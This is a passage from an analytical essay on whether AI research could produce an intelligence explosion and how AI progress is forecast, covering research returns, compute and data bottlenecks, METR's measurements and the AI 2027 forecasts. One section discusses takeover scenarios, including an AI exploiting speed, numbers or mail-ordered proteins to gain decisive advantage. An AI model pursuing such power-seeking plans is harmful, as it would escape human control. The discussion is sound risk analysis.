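Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could transform society, is generally more inclined to expect an explosion but takes this problem seriously. He suggests that software might improve half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve *r*. An estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.6, and each doubling would then take 1.6 times as long as the last. Ho leans against an explosion for this reason, though he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15%.

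If both corrections are right, they roughly cancel out, leaving *r* close to its original value and still very uncertain. That uncertainty matters because a small change in *r* near 1 decides whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### Do ideas get too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that growth fast enough for an intelligence explosion would be extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth like this can also stop. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the data of its time but implied an infinite number of people by 2026.

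Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took about 18 times as much research as it had at the start.

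That doesn't rule out an explosion, because the formula for *S* already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Even at an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last. An explosion requires researchers to speed up by more than the problems get harder. In the chip example, 43 years at that pace is about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold increase in research is about four. By the same formula, this gives an *r* of roughly 5, so one of Thorstad's best examples of declining productivity has returns far above the threshold. Better chips didn't produce an explosion because people and factories still had to do most of the work of designing and making their successors.

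Thorstad acknowledges that some models include falling productivity, but replies that even a small decline compounds over many rounds of improvement. This is a fair objection to extrapolating a thousandfold or a millionfold. An *r* estimated from the past decade is weak evidence about the twentieth doubling from now, when the remaining ideas may be much harder to find than the formula implies.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

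Research also slows down when it depends on something that researchers can't increase. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the work can go faster and the rest can't. The whole algorithm can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the nine tenths become. In AI research, the obvious candidate for such a limit is the computing power needed for experiments. Copies of an AI researcher can generate ideas quickly, but testing an idea may take thousands of chips for weeks.

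Economists often describe such cases with a formula like the one behind Jones's ceiling on research speed. If thinking *L* and computing power *C* are equally important at the start, research speed is

(½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, unlimited thinking with the same computing power raises the speed by at most 2^(−1/ρ). That is 2-fold at a ρ of −1, 4-fold at −0.5 and 32-fold at −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives about 30 for the last case. A 30-fold speed-up would still fit 30 years of software progress into one, so a ceiling on speed is not necessarily a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

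If ρ is positive, thinking can replace computing power without limit, and this bottleneck disappears. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate ρ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, thinking and computing power appear to be substitutes. But when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two inputs were complements, meaning that more thinking helps less and less without more chips. The data therefore support either side, depending on how large an experiment has to be for researchers to learn something from it about frontier models.

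Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments, just as the technician needed only ten tests instead of about 500 to find the infected blood sample. According to Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a superintelligent AI might be only about three times as productive as people at AI research if progress comes from many small steps that each need fresh results, but a thousand times as productive if people regularly overlook breakthroughs that their existing results already point to. The essay's advice is to prepare for either.

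### How much AI has sped up so far

There is now some direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, though it comes from a company with an interest in the answer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the question at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to help from AI.

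The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

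Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that *r* is above 1. If a company gives every researcher a good assistant, progress may double in speed once and then continue at the new speed. Anthropic also kept adding computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, but a takeoff driven by software alone would have to continue when computing power hardly grows. The result is strong evidence against the view that AI contributes little to AI research, and weaker evidence about how far the process can go.

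### Judging ideas before the big run

AI research contains a problem much like those where simple rules do well. A company can afford few of the largest training runs, so it must use the results of smaller runs to choose which ideas to include. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. The reverse also happens. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but such training became extremely useful with later models.

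The charity that chose between programmes shows what better judgement would be worth. Suppose the true values of research ideas have a variance of 1, and small experiments measure them with an error variance of 4. The idea that looks best is then worth this much on average:

| Ideas tested | With the original errors | With errors half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
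| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.29 |

Halving the typical error helps about as much as testing ten times as many ideas. An AI company that can produce endless ideas but can't tell which ones will work in a large model gains much less than you would expect from the number of ideas.

AI still seems weaker at this kind of judgement than at writing code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This first round tested only one technique, so the agents might do better or worse on others.

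AI does well when it can improve a clear measure step by step. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made a piece of AlphaFold's code over 15% faster than the best human versions. The expert engineers who set the task said the system's strategy was similar to the best human ones, "but executed better". In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI helped with four recent improvements. People had made some of the deeper improvements, such as Muon, a new training algorithm that came from original research and cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

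Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a researcher who has to decide what to try next.

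The scores are rising quickly, though. The leading models in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) averaged 65% in October. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November. These tasks also differ from choosing which training method to scale up, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two case studies to examine projects without a fixed target. The accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), explains why the remaining weaknesses matter so much. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 99% of the work at that speed, the project goes about 50 times as fast. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from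 automating the last few tasks, and research judgement could be one of them.

There are reasons to expect AI's research judgement to improve. AI has already found new ideas in mathematics, where a computer can check every attempt. An AI company can check research judgement by having a model predict the results of experiments and then running them. Small experiments give plenty of practice, but the largest runs are so rare and expensive that even a company with perfect records has few examples to learn from. Davidson agrees that data on good research taste are much scarcer than data on coding, and thinks this could delay the point at which AI takes over AI research.

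### Does superintelligence need data from the outside world?

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that it would quickly become superhuman at everything else. He argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet contains a lot of text about running companies or negotiating, but very few step-by-step records of people doing either. Coding is an exception because the text online is the work itself.

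One of Reed's examples is the card game Dominion. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for it but isn't very good at playing it. Training a model on such advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would get more out of each example, but it would still need examples.

Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either. An AI in a data centre can practise selling to simulated customers, but it can't know whether real ones would behave the same way, and people often don't know what they want until they have to choose. A company that optimises its AI against such tests may get better scores without better results. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. As evidence, Reed says software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept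 on SWE-Bench, a programming test.

The best reply comes from Davidson, who distinguishes what a network has learned from how it learns. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method DeepMind used to train AlphaZero works for both. Transformers were first used for text but also work for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved on the savannah, and people now use that same ability to learn string theory. If AI researchers invented a method that let AI learn as efficiently as a person, it would probably also work outside the data centre.

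A company could also test this in advance by developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, then seeing how quickly it learned accounting software or an unfamiliar computer game. The new method would still need data on each job, but far less than today's models need. Davidson suggests recording 1,000 people in each job for four months, which would give more than 300 years of experience. He expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year of a software explosion.

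Davidson's distinction answers Reed's point about efficient learners fairly well, because an AI that learns quickly on the job doesn't need to know the job beforehand. It doesn't fully answer the point about simulations. TabPFN, the network trained on invented tables, does well on real tables only because its inventors made the invented ones realistic enough. Digital tests would show whether a learning method transfers to other digital tasks, but not whether it works with customers who change their minds or machines that wear out.

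Recordings also show what an expert did but not what would have happened otherwise, and more hours of video won't change that. An AI might learn to run a meeting within months from recordings of a thousand managers. But if it takes ten years to find out whether a merger was a good idea, four months of recordings won't show how any of the recorded merger decisions turned out.

Reed expects delays of this kind to add up, and thinks they could lengthen a takeoff by several years. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, he imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera. Collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt wouldn't work, and engineers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Companies may also refuse to share their data, though Davidson thinks high prices and exclusive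 deals would persuade many of them.

A lack of data could also slow AI research. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of posts and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a new technique, no such material will exist yet. Davidson calls the resulting delay a "paradigm tax" and thinks it would slow each step without stopping the acceleration. Suppose the first big step would have taken four months and the next one month. If both take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second is still four times as fast. This argument holds only if the percentage delay stays about the same at every step. If each new technique were harder to teach than the last, the delay would grow and *r* would effectively be lower.

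### Planning against speed and numbers

Some stories of takeoff end with an AI that outwits everyone through brilliant long-range plans. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that such plans would bring little advantage because chaos and other people's choices disrupt them. Beyond some horizon, they argued, more planning skill hardly helps. People could also use AI tools for short-term tasks, which would leave a long-range planner with only a small edge over them.

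A simple calculation supports the point about planning. Suppose that each month there is a 20% chance of a surprise that makes the rest of a plan worthless, and that each month in which the plan still works is worth 1. A plan for the next *n* months is worth

0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^*n* = 4 × (1 − 0.8^*n*).

A six-month plan is worth 2.95, a one-year plan 3.73 and an endless plan 4. The endless plan is therefore worth only 7% more than the one-year plan. Reed describes a similar limit on planning in the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks working out his strategy, but within about five minutes of starting a twelve-hour game, it no longer resembles what is happening.

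But an AI might not need to see far ahead if it can act fast. The one-year plan has a 7% chance of lasting the full year. If an AI can carry out the same steps ten times as fast, it finishes in about five weeks, and the chance that no surprise gets in the way is 77%. The chance is higher because surprises have less time to happen, even though the AI predicts them no better than a person does. Acting faster doesn't help with steps that have to wait for a factory, a harvest or an election.

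The number of AIs could matter as much as their speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which 30,000 expert-level AIs become 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the specific figures. Second Thoughts adds that AIs don't get tired, and that a team that depends on one expert can copy that expert. These advantages would help even if each AI planned no better than a good human strategist.

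Technical superiority might also make clever strategy unnecessary. In Reed's board game, a player with a much better fleet could recover from several bad plans. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machines. The scenario doesn't depend on long-range prediction of human behaviour, but it does depend on two assumptions, that the machines are possible and that the AI can build them with few failed experiments. Denain and Ho's complaint applies here, since being very good at AI research doesn't show that either assumption is true.

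Barak and Edelman's point about AI tools also means that a dangerous AI would have to be well ahead of the AI that other people are using. Leads have been short recently. According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4 has led for as long as GPT-4 did, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A three-month lead makes a company's software 19% better than its rival's if software gets twice as good every year, but eight times as good if that happens every month. A faster takeoff could therefore turn an ordinary lead in time into a very large lead in quality, unless rivals copy or steal the improvements.

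## What follows for forecasts of AI capabilities

People who think AI is levelling off often point to a graph of test scores that rise quickly and then flatten. Scores can flatten because models are already close to the maximum score, because chance limits how high anyone could score, or because the current method has stopped improving. A forecaster needs to know which cause applies, because each implies something different about the next model.

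### Why scores flatten

If models already answer 97% of a test's questions correctly, the next model can gain at most three points, however much better it is. The limit may be lower, because answer keys contain mistakes. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores about 95%. Harder questions would show whether newer models are still better than older ones.

Chance limits how accurately a model can predict, and asking harder questions doesn't remove that limit. Researchers can sometimes find the limit by measuring the same thing twice. For example, if a clinic takes each patient's blood pressure on two days and the two sets of readings have a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of the variation in single readings comes from lasting differences between patients. The rest comes from day-to-day changes and the instrument. A model given only lasting facts about the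 patients can't predict single readings with an *R*² above 0.8, which is called the noise ceiling. If successive models stop improving at 0.78, they have nearly reached it. If they stop at 0.4, better information or a better method could still help a lot, because chance isn't the main obstacle.

A method can also stop improving well short of any limit, as matrix multiplication did for 36 years before OpenAI's AI found a better method. The clearest sign of this is that a different method does better with the same information. Comparing models with a strong simple baseline also helps. If repeating last week's figure scores as well as every model, the models may have learned little beyond that rule, so their flat scores don't show that there is nothing more to learn. Fresh questions matter because the old ones may have been in the training data, which would make scores on the old test start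 too high and leave little room for visible improvement.

Forecasting a plateau makes sense where somebody has measured the noise, but neither a flattening curve nor a low score is enough by itself. In November 2026, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models on such work because no program can check the results. That is a reason to expect slower progress, but one round of tests can't show that progress has stopped.

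### The same progress on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year and tests them all on the same questions:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The yearly gain in the share of correct answers falls from 23 percentage points to 3, so by that measure progress has almost stopped. But the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially, which means their logarithm rises in a straight line.

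The scale also affects the forecast. In year 3, someone who expects another 15 points a year would predict that the score will reach 98% within a year. Someone who extends the trend in the logarithm would predict that it will take two years. The second forecast is correct here, but on another test the trend might be a straight line on a different scale.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing scale measures how much better one AI is than another. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's best-known measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, grows exponentially. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different scales. He found that each extra 6% of METR's tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of that length.

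Taking either scale literally can lead to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 293 minutes on METR's measure and Opus 4.6 scored 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The choice of tests can also affect measured progress. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. But around then researchers also introduced many new mathematics and coding tests, which suited those models and separated strong models from weak ones more sharply. Lewis suggests this could explain some of the apparent acceleration, though he says the evidence is far from conclusive.

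### A straight line for ForecastBench

Forecasting AI progress is itself a problem with little data, because AI has only one history and each leading model adds one data point. Simple rules often do well in these conditions, and the forecasts of when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench are a good example.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. A line fitted to the models' scores reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that models would take 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted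 one to two.

The institute drew the line again in early 2026 and announced likely parity that July. It also made separate forecasts for the two kinds of question:

| Questions | Parity forecast in October 2025 | Parity forecast in early 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI drew level in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | An AI ranked higher by July 2026 |
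| All | November 2026 | November 2026 | Likely parity by July 2026 |

The overall date was later than the other two, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question, and an overall leader has to do well on both.

This is a good record for a straight-line forecast and strong evidence against Silver's timeline, provided the comparison with the 2024 human scores is sound. But the 95% interval was 25 months wide, and the three forecasts shared many models and questions, so they are weaker evidence than three independent successes. "Parity" means only that the institute found no clear difference.

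The line was compared with people's guesses, so it did not beat a detailed model. Even if it had, one success would be weak evidence that it was the better method. A method that is right 80% of the time is only 1.6 times as likely to succeed on a given occasion as one that is right half the time.

Other people expected AI to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. These forecasts could still be right, because beating the score is harder than tying with it. Some respondents also thought an early win would mean little, because with so many AI entries, one might eventually beat the score by luck.

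The line also can't continue for long. If the score kept falling by 0.016 a year from 0.101, it would reach zero in a little over six years, and AI would then predict the answer to every question perfectly. Irreducible error will slow the improvement before then, but the line's accuracy so far doesn't show when.

### METR's time horizons

The most influential trend line in AI forecasting comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

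chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^α).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and α is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If α is 1, the model succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as *h*.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. It is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

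METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added longer tasks and revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

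The accuracy of a forecast therefore depended on which trend line the forecaster used. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, doubling every seven months would give about 10 hours by November 2026, and doubling every 131 days would give about 26 hours. Both are below a 40-hour week, but the second, which is based on recent data, is much closer. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

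Several forecasters tried to improve on the line. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had seen good reasons to expect a leap in 2025, perhaps to eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth, then about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so growth showed no sign of slowing by November.

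Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, stayed closer to the trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By March she thought 24 was much too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

By then models had also nearly saturated the test. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

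Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's more flexible curve also predicted better in cross-validation than METR's simpler one, so there was enough data to justify the extra complexity. If Fithian is right, the rapid growth since 2025 is more impressive than it looks, because it came after AIs had passed the range where progress was easy.

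### AI 2027 and its successors

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever drove past progress will continue. Others build structural models, which are meant to represent the causes of progress, such as computing power, research staff and help from AI. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its timelines model started from METR's time horizons but allowed each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. Under the model's central assumptions, an AI that could outdo the best human programmers would arrive in 2027 or 2028.

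Critics objected that the assumption about faster doublings largely determined the answer. Suppose a five-hour horizon takes five months to double. These are the times to reach two possible thresholds for automating all coding:

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 43 months | 30 months |
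| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 78 months | 40 months |

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting level. The first three doublings take 13.6 months, compared with 15 if the doubling time stays constant, and this difference is hard to detect in noisy data. The threshold is also uncertain. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his threshold from a horizon of three years of work to one year, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

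The published graph also contained an error. After GPT-5's release, a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the model's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, while the graph showed a four-hour horizon by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later found that progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve but 1.04 times as fast as the curve they had meant to draw.

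*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Its team's own review of all the numerical predictions put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. One of the biggest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, where the best model scored 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. By August 2026, the team put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), erred in the other direction. It modelled in more detail how AI would speed up research, which made the forecast for automating all coding three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to better modelling and less to new evidence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, had moved their own median dates earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032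 to mid-2030.

In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a simpler method that uses three numbers. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current factor of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a factor of 20 when AI can do all the coding. The result has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months, so AI would be able to do all the coding around May 2028. With a current factor of 1.04, roughly the lowest Kokotajlo thought possible, reaching 19 would take about 44 months.

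Kokotajlo was struck that this method, METR's horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone must have sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

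That milestone hasn't been reached, so nobody can yet say which model predicted it best. METR's estimate of the speed-up is also uncertain, and if the true value is near the bottom of its range, the model did better than its authors now think. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by returning to simple methods. Several extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These dates aren't independent evidence, because several of the methods rely on METR's report.

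### What a trend line can't foresee

Structural models still have an advantage when the causes of progress change, for example if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or if AI takes over much of the research. A trend line fitted to recent data can adapt to such a change, but only after the change has started to affect the results.

Suppose an index of AI ability has risen by 15 points a year while companies steadily increased both their training runs and their research. Two structural models could explain this equally well:

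| Points gained per year | If larger training runs give 10 and research gives 5 | If larger training runs give 5 and research gives 10 |
|---|---|---|
| So far | 15 | 15 |
| Training runs stop growing | 5 | 10 |
| AI doubles the pace of research | 20 | 25 |

A trend line predicts 15 in every row. Both structural models correctly predict the direction of each change, but they give different sizes, and the past data can't be used to tell which is right. Similarly, when two cues nearly always occur together, it is hard to determine by regression how to divide the weight between them.

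Structural models also need forecasts of their inputs, and those forecasts often come from trend lines. The AI Futures Project describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson that predicted AI of roughly human ability in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With updated figures, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

To separate the two causes, forecasters need periods when one changes and the other doesn't. Anthropic's recent speed-up may be such a period, since METR found that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he raises his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately. The speed-up counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments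 would prevent AI from accelerating research at all, but such a shortage could still slow research later.
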